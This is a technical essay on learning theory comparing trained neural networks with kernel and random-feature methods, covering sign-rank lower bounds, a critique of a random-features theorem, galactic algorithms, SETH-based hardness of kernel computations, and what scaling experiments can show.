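Zhang and colleagues had put both questions to VALG, a system of AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, along with seven other problems from COLT 2026. VALG solved two of the nine in full. On these two it made three attempts each, which took between 8 and 15 hours, and a separate agent scored the progress at no more than 5.25 out of 10 for gradient descent and 3 for queries. The three theorems that Zhang and colleagues present all bound the number of features from above, which is the direction that Patel's result rules out in general, so each needs extra assumptions:

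- If a two-layer ReLU network without biases learns a class of odd functions, with h(−x) = −h(x), to an error below 1/(2(d + 1)), then every function in the class is the sign of a linear function of the d input bits. The reason is that max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, so the odd part of such a network is linear.
- If training almost never switches a neuron on or off for any input, a network of constant depth L and P parameters can be replaced by P^L random features, up to a small error. This is close to the lazy regime.
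- If the average outputs of a query learner span a space of dimension polynomial in Q/τ², then the dimension complexity is polynomial in Q/τ² too.

The last assumption contains most of what had to be proved. Zhang and colleagues say the remaining step is to prove that a similar space always has dimension at most C·Q/τ². Patel's class is a counterexample to this bound.

### Intersections of two halfspaces

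Intersections of two halfspaces, a more familiar class, also have a large gap. Such a function is true where two linear inequalities both hold. Learning these functions under every distribution is a long-standing problem, and in 2026 Alman, Patel and Servedio found an algorithm that takes time 2^(Õ(√d)). In October, Bun and Juvekar (2026) proved in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* that the class has dimension complexity 2^Ω(d). At d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, the algorithm takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while a method with fixed features needs 2^10,000 of them. The algorithm does not train a network, so this does not bear on the gradient question, but it shows that fixed features are also weak on a class other than Patel's blocks.

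GPT-6 Astra found the first version of the proof. In the hard family, each input has two halves x₁ and x₂ of d numbers each, and each target has two weight vectors y₁ and y₂. The target is true if s₁ = ⟨x₁, y₁⟩ and s₂ = ⟨x₂, y₂⟩ are both negative. Suppose some features represent all the targets. Then averaging the predictor over all inputs and targets with the same s₁ and s₂ gives a smooth function H(s₁, s₂) that is negative in one quadrant of the plane and positive in the other three.

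No polynomial has this pattern. Close to the origin, the terms of lowest degree dominate. If that degree is even, the polynomial has the same sign at (s₁, s₂) and (−s₁, −s₂), but the pattern requires different signs in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive and the one where both are negative. If the degree is odd, the polynomial has different signs at those two points, but the pattern requires a plus in both mixed quadrants, which are opposite each other. A low-degree polynomial approximates H very closely near the origin, so H must be exponentially small there. Most pairs of random unit vectors have inner products close to zero, so the predictor's output is tiny on average. This requires exponentially many features, by a refinement of Forster's argument.

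### Features that may make mistakes

As with the decision lists of Kamath and colleagues, allowing some error can reduce the number of features enormously.

In Bun and Juvekar's hard family, 2d + 1 features (the 2d input numbers and a constant) are enough for an error of 1/3 under any distribution. One linear classifier on these features tests the first inequality, another tests the second, and a third always answers "false". If both inequalities hold, the first two classifiers are right. If exactly one holds, the classifier for the other inequality and the third classifier are right. If neither holds, all three are right. At least two of the three are right on every input, so under any distribution one of them has an error of at most 1/3.

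This example is based on the ε-approximate sign-rank, a measure that Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine introduced in 2025. It is the smallest number of features that can be fixed in advance so that, for every function in the class and every input distribution, some choice of weights has error at most ε.

Patel's class behaves similarly if we require only a small advantage over random guessing. Every term is the sign of a linear function of the bits, so using the m³ bits and a constant as features already gives an advantage of order 1/m under every distribution. Boosting raises this to high accuracy by taking a vote among many linear classifiers. Such a vote is a two-layer network, and in general no linear function of the same features can reproduce it.

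For parities of d bits, Bindua and colleagues show that the approximate sign-rank is at most d^(O(√d log(1/ε))). With d = 10,000 and the constants ignored, that is about 10⁴⁰⁰ features, compared with Forster's lower bound of about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ for exact signs. By the counting argument, a small squared error on uniform inputs requires nearly 2ᵈ features, so the outputs of these smaller predictors must vary widely in size even though most of their signs are correct. Bindua and colleagues' lower bound for parities is only of order d, so even this standard hard example has no proven exponential lower bound for approximate signs.

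### The random-features theorem of 2025

A year before Barzilai's result, Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, published a theorem that seems to say the opposite. Suppose that T steps of mini-batch SGD on a model with P parameters learn a class accurately under every distribution, with gradients rounded to multiples of ρ and batches large enough for the rounding to hide single examples. Draw a target at random from the class, in any way you like. With probability 99%, a linear combination of random features approximates it, and the number of features is polynomial in TP/ρ². The proof has four steps:

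1. With such batches, SGD achieves no more than TP statistical queries of tolerance ρ/8.
2. The class therefore has an SQ dimension N of at most order TP/ρ² under every distribution.
3. So two random functions f and g from the class cannot be almost uncorrelated on average. If the learner draws g at random and uses one labelled example to choose between g and −g, it predicts f slightly better than a coin flip, by an amount of order 1/N⁸.
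4. Boosting combines many such functions g into an accurate predictor. The final count is of order N^24.01 features.

The condition on the rounding is necessary, because with fine enough gradients or small enough batches SGD can again simulate Gaussian elimination.

Patel's learner shows that the SQ dimension of the block class is at most 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))). The theorem then implies that 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))) random features approximate most of the targets. This does not contradict the 2^Ω(m) bound, which applies to features that represent every target without error. Karchmer and Malach allow a small error and exclude a small fraction of the targets. They give an example in which representing every target without error takes 2^Ω(d^(1/4)) features, while approximating most of them takes on the order of 1/ε features, regardless of d.

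As stated, though, their theorem appears to be too strong. It allows the input distribution to depend on the target, whereas the third step averages over targets for a distribution fixed in advance. One example where this matters is a plane with q² + q + 1 points in which every line has q + 1 points and any two lines meet in exactly one. The targets are the lines, with label 1 for points on the line, and the input distribution puts half of its probability on the points of the target line and half on the other points. Each random line used as a feature contains one point of the target line. With q = 1,009 and 50 such features, all the features are therefore constant on about 95% of the inputs, both on and off the target line, and the error is close to 1/2. But this class has VC dimension 2, so its SQ dimension stays bounded, and the number of features given by the theorem does not grow with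 q.

Better features might exist for lines, but not for every class of this kind. Bindua and colleagues prove that some classes of VC dimension 2, with n functions on n inputs, have an approximate sign-rank of at least order √n/log² n. Karchmer and Malach's bound would be a constant for these classes, however the target is drawn. A minimax argument would then extend it from most targets to all of them, using about log n times as many features. That total would be far below √n/log² n, contradicting Bindua and colleagues' result. The third step does support the weaker claim that, for a distribution fixed in advance, a random member of the class has some advantage on a typical target.

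For Patel's class and any one input distribution, the label-free version of Barzilai's first step produces 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))) features that, with high probability, approximate any given target. If the features must be exact on every input, at least 2^Ω(m) are needed. The approximate sign-rank of the class concerns features that may make mistakes but must work for all distributions at once, and these results don't determine whether it is closer to 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))) or to 2^Ω(m).

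## Whether the distinction matters at real problem sizes

If we set the hidden constants to 1, Barzilai's network beats fixed features only on inputs of about 2 × 10²⁴ bits, and the layered theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li does not guarantee any gap at a million dimensions. Both results are super-polynomial separations, which theorists usually value above polynomial ones. The argument for this preference has four premises: polynomial time does not depend on the machine, no increase in resources closes a super-polynomial gap, polynomial algorithms for natural problems tend to be fast, and a super-polynomial gap points to a difference in mechanism.

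### Machines and subroutines

Two kinds of machine can both solve a problem in polynomial time but with different exponents. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of d² steps to check whether a string of d symbols reads the same backwards, because its head must travel repeatedly between the two ends. A machine with two tapes needs only on the order of d steps, because it can copy the string onto the second tape and compare the two copies in opposite directions.

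Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, adds an argument from logic. Cobham gave axioms for the "efficiently computable" functions without mentioning machines or running times. Under these axioms, for example, sums and products are efficient, and so are functions built from efficient ones by applying one to the output of another or by a restricted form of repetition. The smallest set of functions that satisfies the axioms is exactly the set computable in polynomial time. Aaronson concedes that the axioms build in polynomial growth indirectly, because one of them includes a function that squares the number of digits. Logicians found characterizations without this flaw in the 1990s.

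Chaining procedures also changes exponents, and the total running time stays polynomial only if the number of stages is fixed. If each of L stages takes quadratic time and writes an output as long as its running time, the whole chain takes d^(2^L) steps.

Nobody trains networks on a one-tape Turing machine, and moving a program between modern computers usually changes its running time by only a constant or logarithmic factor. In practice, then, exponents are nearly as stable as the polynomial label. Padding the input can also change that label, even when the machine and algorithm stay the same. The first premise therefore gives polynomial time a modest advantage as a standard.

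### Larger budgets and crossover points

If a learner takes dᶜ steps, multiplying the step budget by B multiplies the largest feasible d by B^(1/c), regardless of the original budget. For a super-polynomial learner, this factor shrinks towards 1 as d grows, and any budget that grows as a fixed power of d is eventually too small.

The table gives the largest d that each budget allows.

| Running time | 10²⁰ operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
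|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 10¹³ |
| d³ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| d¹⁰ | 100 | 199 | 398 |
| d^(log₂ d) | 284 | 427 | 627 |
| 2ᵈ | 66 | 76 | 86 |

A thousandfold increase in compute budget helps the d³ learner a great deal and the exponential learner hardly at all, as the premise predicts. But it only doubles the largest input the d¹⁰ learner can handle, and that learner handles smaller inputs than the quasi-polynomial one at all three budgets.

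How soon a super-polynomial rate overtakes a polynomial one depends on how fast its exponent grows. The next table shows where several such rates overtake d³ and d¹⁰ for good.

| Running time | Overtakes d³ at | Overtakes d¹⁰ at |
|---|---|---|
| 2ᵈ | 10 | 59 |
| d^(log₂ d) | 8 | 1,024 |
| d^(√(log₂ d)) | 512 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| d^(log₂ log₂ d) | 256 | 2^1,024, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 1.00000001ᵈ | 6.8 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |

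No data set will ever have 2^1,024 coordinates. The kernel exponent in the layered theorem grows about as slowly.

Aaronson mentions a more extreme pair of running times, 1.00000001ᵈ and d^10,000. The polynomial algorithm is faster only once d exceeds about 3 × 10¹³, and at that size both need around 10^135,000 steps.

Critics of complexity theory conclude from such cases that a statement about growth implies nothing about any particular d. Aaronson accepts this as a matter of logic but replies with the example of chess. Perfect play on the standard board takes perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, so strictly speaking the theory cannot explain why chess is hard. But chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time, and it seems reasonable to explain the difficulty of the 8 × 8 game by that result. He argues that an asymptotic result should count as an explanation until someone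 shows that the constants are ridiculous, because experience suggests that they rarely are.

For separations between networks and kernels, we can often check the constants. In the layered theorem they are unrealistic, at least in the current proof. The counting bound for parities has no hidden constants. At d = 1,000, it gives the same number of examples whether k is fixed at 10 or set to log₂ d, which rounds to 10. So we don't have to rely on asymptotics for kernels. The uncertainty is mostly about networks, where the proofs hide constants or give very loose bounds.

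### Small exponents and galactic algorithms

Running times like d^10,000 are possible. By the time hierarchy theorem, a machine can solve some problems in d³ steps but not in d², and the same holds for every higher exponent. Such large exponents rarely come up, however, and Aaronson lists the reason as an open question. Part of the answer may be selection, since an algorithm with exponent 50 is unlikely to become well known.

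Exponents also tend to fall once a first polynomial bound exists, as they did for k-juntas on uniform inputs. But the exponent for juntas still grows with k, as it does for kernel methods with the degree of the target. The third premise is weaker in learning theory than in the theory of algorithms because the exponent often depends on a parameter of the problem.

A small exponent does not guarantee a fast algorithm. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for an algorithm that has excellent asymptotic performance but that nobody would use on any data on Earth.

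- **Graph minors.** For a fixed small graph H, an algorithm can test whether a large graph contains H as a minor, meaning that one can obtain H by deleting parts of the large graph and merging neighbouring vertices. The time grows only as the square of the number of vertices. But when H has just four vertices, the constant in the general algorithm exceeds a tower of 65,536 twos.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The best known exponent is about 2.37, compared with 3 for the schoolbook method. In theory this would speed up kernel ridge regression, but the constants are so large that no practical software uses these methods.
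- **Satisfiability.** Anthropic's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis independently of OpenAI's in October 2026. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, its algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables.

The first two examples have small exponents, so they satisfy the premise as stated, but they are still useless. The premise therefore has to cover constants as well as exponents. Defenders can reply that galactic algorithms are exceptions and that some become practical. Robert Gallager's 1960 error-correcting codes required too much computation to decode on the computers of the time, but engineers rediscovered them in 1996, and many communication systems now use them.

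### Tuning or mechanism

Tuning can change the exponent in the number of examples a learner needs. For the target t³ − 3t, using each example twice in SGD reduces the number of examples needed from about d² to about d. A gap between d and d² might therefore disappear once someone improves the slower learner.

A super-polynomial lower bound rules out more than a polynomial one. For example, a super-polynomial gap between kernel methods and network training proves that kernel methods cannot imitate every training run with only polynomial overhead.

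However, a family of classes can prove the same thing even if each class has only a polynomial gap. Suppose a kernel method could imitate any training run of T steps in Tᶜ steps, with the same constant c for all problems. For each k, consider a class that the network learns in C(k)·d³ steps but that kernel methods need dᵏ steps to learn. The imitation would take C(k)ᶜ·d^(3c) steps, which is less than dᵏ when k > 3c and d is large enough. This contradicts the lower bound, so no kernel method can imitate every training run with only a polynomial slowdown.

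Knowing whether a separation is polynomial or super-polynomial also gives little information about what the network does. In a single-index model, gradient descent finds the hidden direction and then solves a problem in one variable, whether the degree of the target is fixed at 10 or grows with d. Some super-polynomial gaps disappear if the kernel method is allowed to select the relevant variables first. To learn about the mechanism, one has to look at how the proof shows that training succeeds.

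### When d or d² decides

Small differences between exponents can matter more in practice than the difference between polynomial and super-polynomial growth. For example, if the target is quadratic in one hidden direction and the input dimension is d, SGD needs about d examples and a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, that is about 10,000 examples for SGD and 100 million for the kernel.

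Standard kernel ridge regression takes n³ operations for elimination. It also needs on the order of n² memory, as *Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization* (2026) notes. The table compares the two sample sizes, assuming ten cents per label, eight bytes per kernel value and a billion operations a second.

| | n = d = 10,000 | n = d² = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | $1,000 | $10 million |
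| Memory for the kernel matrix | 0.8 gigabytes | 80 petabytes |
| Time for elimination | 17 minutes | 32 million years |

Although both learners are efficient in Valiant's sense, the one in the first column would run on a laptop, while the one in the second column is too slow for anyone to run as written.

In practice, people with 100 million examples would approximate the kernel, for instance with random features, or solve the equations iteratively, rather than use elimination. This could reduce the time considerably, though not the number of labels, which raises the question of how fast a kernel method can be for a given n.

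### Quadratic lower bounds for kernel computations

NP-hardness is too coarse to answer that question, because it cannot distinguish a quadratic algorithm from a linear one. *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt, 2017) instead uses fine-grained complexity, which derives bounds on the exponent itself from an assumption about a well-studied problem. The paper assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which states, informally, that no algorithm for satisfiability with v variables improves on brute force by running in time cᵛ for any constant c < 2, up to a polynomial factor in the formula's length.

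The link to quadratic time is a problem about pairs of vectors:

1. Split the v variables into two halves. Each half has n = 2^(v/2) possible settings.
2. For each setting, write a list of bits with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the setting already makes the clause true and 1 if it does not.
3. Two settings, one from each half, satisfy the whole formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both lists. In other words, the two lists have dot product zero.
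4. Comparing all pairs takes about n² = 2ᵛ steps. An algorithm that found such a pair in n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95v) steps and refute SETH.

A similar bound holds for finding two bit strings, one from each of two sets, that differ in fewer than t places. Backurs and colleagues reduce this problem to training a support vector machine, a kernel method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They use a Gaussian kernel so narrow that each additional differing bit divides its value by at least n¹⁰⁰. They train the machine on each set alone, then on both sets with opposite labels. If no two strings from different sets are close, the sets barely affect each other, and the optimal value for both sets is almost exactly the sum of their separate optimal values, but a close pair breaks this near-equality. Three training runs therefore solve the pair problem,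 so training requires nearly quadratic time under SETH.

Similar bounds hold for kernel ridge regression and kernel principal component analysis. Under SETH, computing one gradient over all m examples for a network with N hidden neurons also takes nearly N × m steps, so no method is much faster than handling the examples one by one.

The kernel bounds apply only when the relative error must be smaller than e^(−c(ln n)²) for every constant c. With c = 1 and a million examples, that is about 10⁻⁸³, while double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits. Learning rarely needs such accuracy, though the bound for training a network's top layer already applies at an error of one part in 4n. Backurs and colleagues present their result as a reason to use SGD, whose running time grows polynomially in 1/ε but is not quadratic in n. Their bounds also do not rule out faster methods for data with low-dimensional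 structure.

Later work has mapped out when quadratic time is necessary:

- *Algorithms and Hardness for Linear Algebra on Geometric Graphs* (2020) extends the hardness of kernel principal component analysis from the Gaussian kernel to a much broader set.
- *Optimal-Degree Polynomial Approximations for Exponentials and Gaussian Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) finds a threshold for computing sums of Gaussian kernel values at many points. The inputs have on the order of log n coordinates, and the allowed error is one over a polynomial in n, far milder than in 2017. If the squared diameter of the data grows more slowly than log n, nearly linear time is enough. If it grows faster, the problem takes nearly quadratic time under SETH.
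- Shah, Silwal and Xu (2025), in *Even Faster Kernel Matrix Linear Algebra via Density Estimation*, multiply a Gaussian kernel matrix by a vector of nonnegative numbers, with relative error ε, in about d·n^1.173/ε^2.173 steps. With a million examples and 10% error, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 600 times faster than computing every entry.

The restriction to nonnegative numbers matters because the weights of a kernel predictor usually have both signs. Shah and colleagues prove that a closely related problem with mixed signs takes nearly quadratic time under SETH. *Improved Algorithms for Kernel Matrix-Vector Multiplication Under Sparsity Assumptions* (2025) gives an algorithm that handles mixed signs in less than quadratic time, but it needs an additional assumption about the matrix.

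All of the quadratic bounds assume SETH. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI has since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and checked the proof with the proof software Lean. This result also refutes SETH in its usual form, which concerns clauses of bounded length, because a subexponential algorithm for clauses with three literals extends to clauses of any fixed length.

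The reductions to kernel problems remain valid, but they need a different assumption. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) points out that most proofs "under SETH" actually use the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which states that finding two vectors with dot product zero takes nearly quadratic time. SETH implies this conjecture, but the converse is not known, so refuting SETH does not refute it. The quadratic bounds still follow if we assume the conjecture directly.

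### A network and several kernels on CIFAR-10

In 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li compared accuracy and computing time on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They took the results for the infinite-width kernels from earlier papers.

| Method | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16-layer residual network, ReLU | 96.27% | 2.5 |
| The same with quadratic activations | 94.68% | 3 |
| Best kernel, built from a random network's layers | 89.8% | about 1,000 |
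| Tangent kernel, infinite width | 81.4% | about 1,000 |
| Tangent kernel of a finite 10-layer network | 72.33% | 20.5 |

The network accuracies are the best of ten runs. Random preprocessing of the images raised the infinite-width tangent kernel's accuracy to 88.36%, so much of the gap between kernels came from details other than the kernels themselves. On CIFAR-100, the 16-layer ReLU network reached 80.28% and the best kernel reached 68.2%.

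The best kernel made almost three times as many mistakes as the ReLU network and took about 400 times as long. A separation compares the times two learners need to reach the same error, and the kernel never reached the network's. Since the network presumably passed the kernel's 89.8% accuracy well before the end of its 2.5-hour run, the ratio at equal accuracy is probably larger than 400.

Most of the kernel's running time probably has little to do with the separation theorems. Elimination with 50,000 examples takes about 10¹⁴ operations, which a GPU finishes in minutes. Most of the time probably goes to computing the kernel for 1.25 billion pairs of images, because each value requires a calculation through all the layers. A faster way to compute these values would cut the 1,000 hours without changing the accuracy. The difference in accuracy is more relevant to the theorems, but it could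 also come from the architecture, the data augmentation or the tuning.

In the lecture slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky lists as an open problem a general comparison of the sample sizes needed by trained networks and by their own tangent kernels. One known result covers parities of two bits, but he notes that it no longer holds with the standard initialization or with three or more bits. He describes the question as unresolved for practical networks, including transformers.

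### What a scaling experiment could show

A time ratio measured at a single input size is compatible with every kind of gap. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. At that size, a ratio of 400 could be a constant factor, a power of d (about d^0.75), a quasi-polynomial factor or an exponential one. The table shows what each of these, fitted to the measured ratio, would predict for larger images.

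| Form of the ratio | d = 3,072 | d = 12,288 | d = 49,152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| d^0.75 | 400 | 1,100 | 3,200 |
| d^(0.064 log₂ d) | 400 | 3,800 | 51,000 |
| 2^(d/355) | 400 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁴¹ |

Larger pictures would not settle the matter, however, because doubling the resolution also changes the task. Neighbouring pixels become more alike, and the extra detail may be irrelevant to the label. A real data set is a single problem and does not determine how the number of relevant features should grow with d.

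With synthetic data, an experimenter can control this growth. A useful experiment would fix the allowed error and a rule for the target, such as parities of log₂ d bits with biased inputs, and measure how many examples and how much time each learner needs as d doubles. Both learners should get equal tuning effort at every size, because a poorly chosen learning rate at large d could look like a growing exponent.

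If the running time is polynomial in d, each doubling of d eventually multiplies the running time by the same factor. For a running time of d^(log₂ d), three doublings from d = 10 would be enough to see that the factor keeps growing, although the last run would take about 10¹² steps.

Slower growth rates are practically impossible to recognize this way. Suppose the true running time is d^(log₂ log₂ d) steps, which rises from about 290,000 at d = 100 to 8.5 × 10¹⁴ at d = 10,000. A fixed power, about d^4.7 times a constant, passes through both points. At d = 1,000 the two curves differ by less than a factor of two, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide.

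No experiment can confirm or refute an asymptotic claim, because an experiment covers only finitely many values of d, and some polynomial passes through any finite set of points. Aaronson lists this among the standard criticisms of complexity theory. An experiment can, however, measure the exponent over a range of sizes. For someone choosing between a network and a kernel method at d = 10,000, an exponent measured between d = 1,000 and d = 10,000 is more useful than a proof about values of d beyond 2^1,024.
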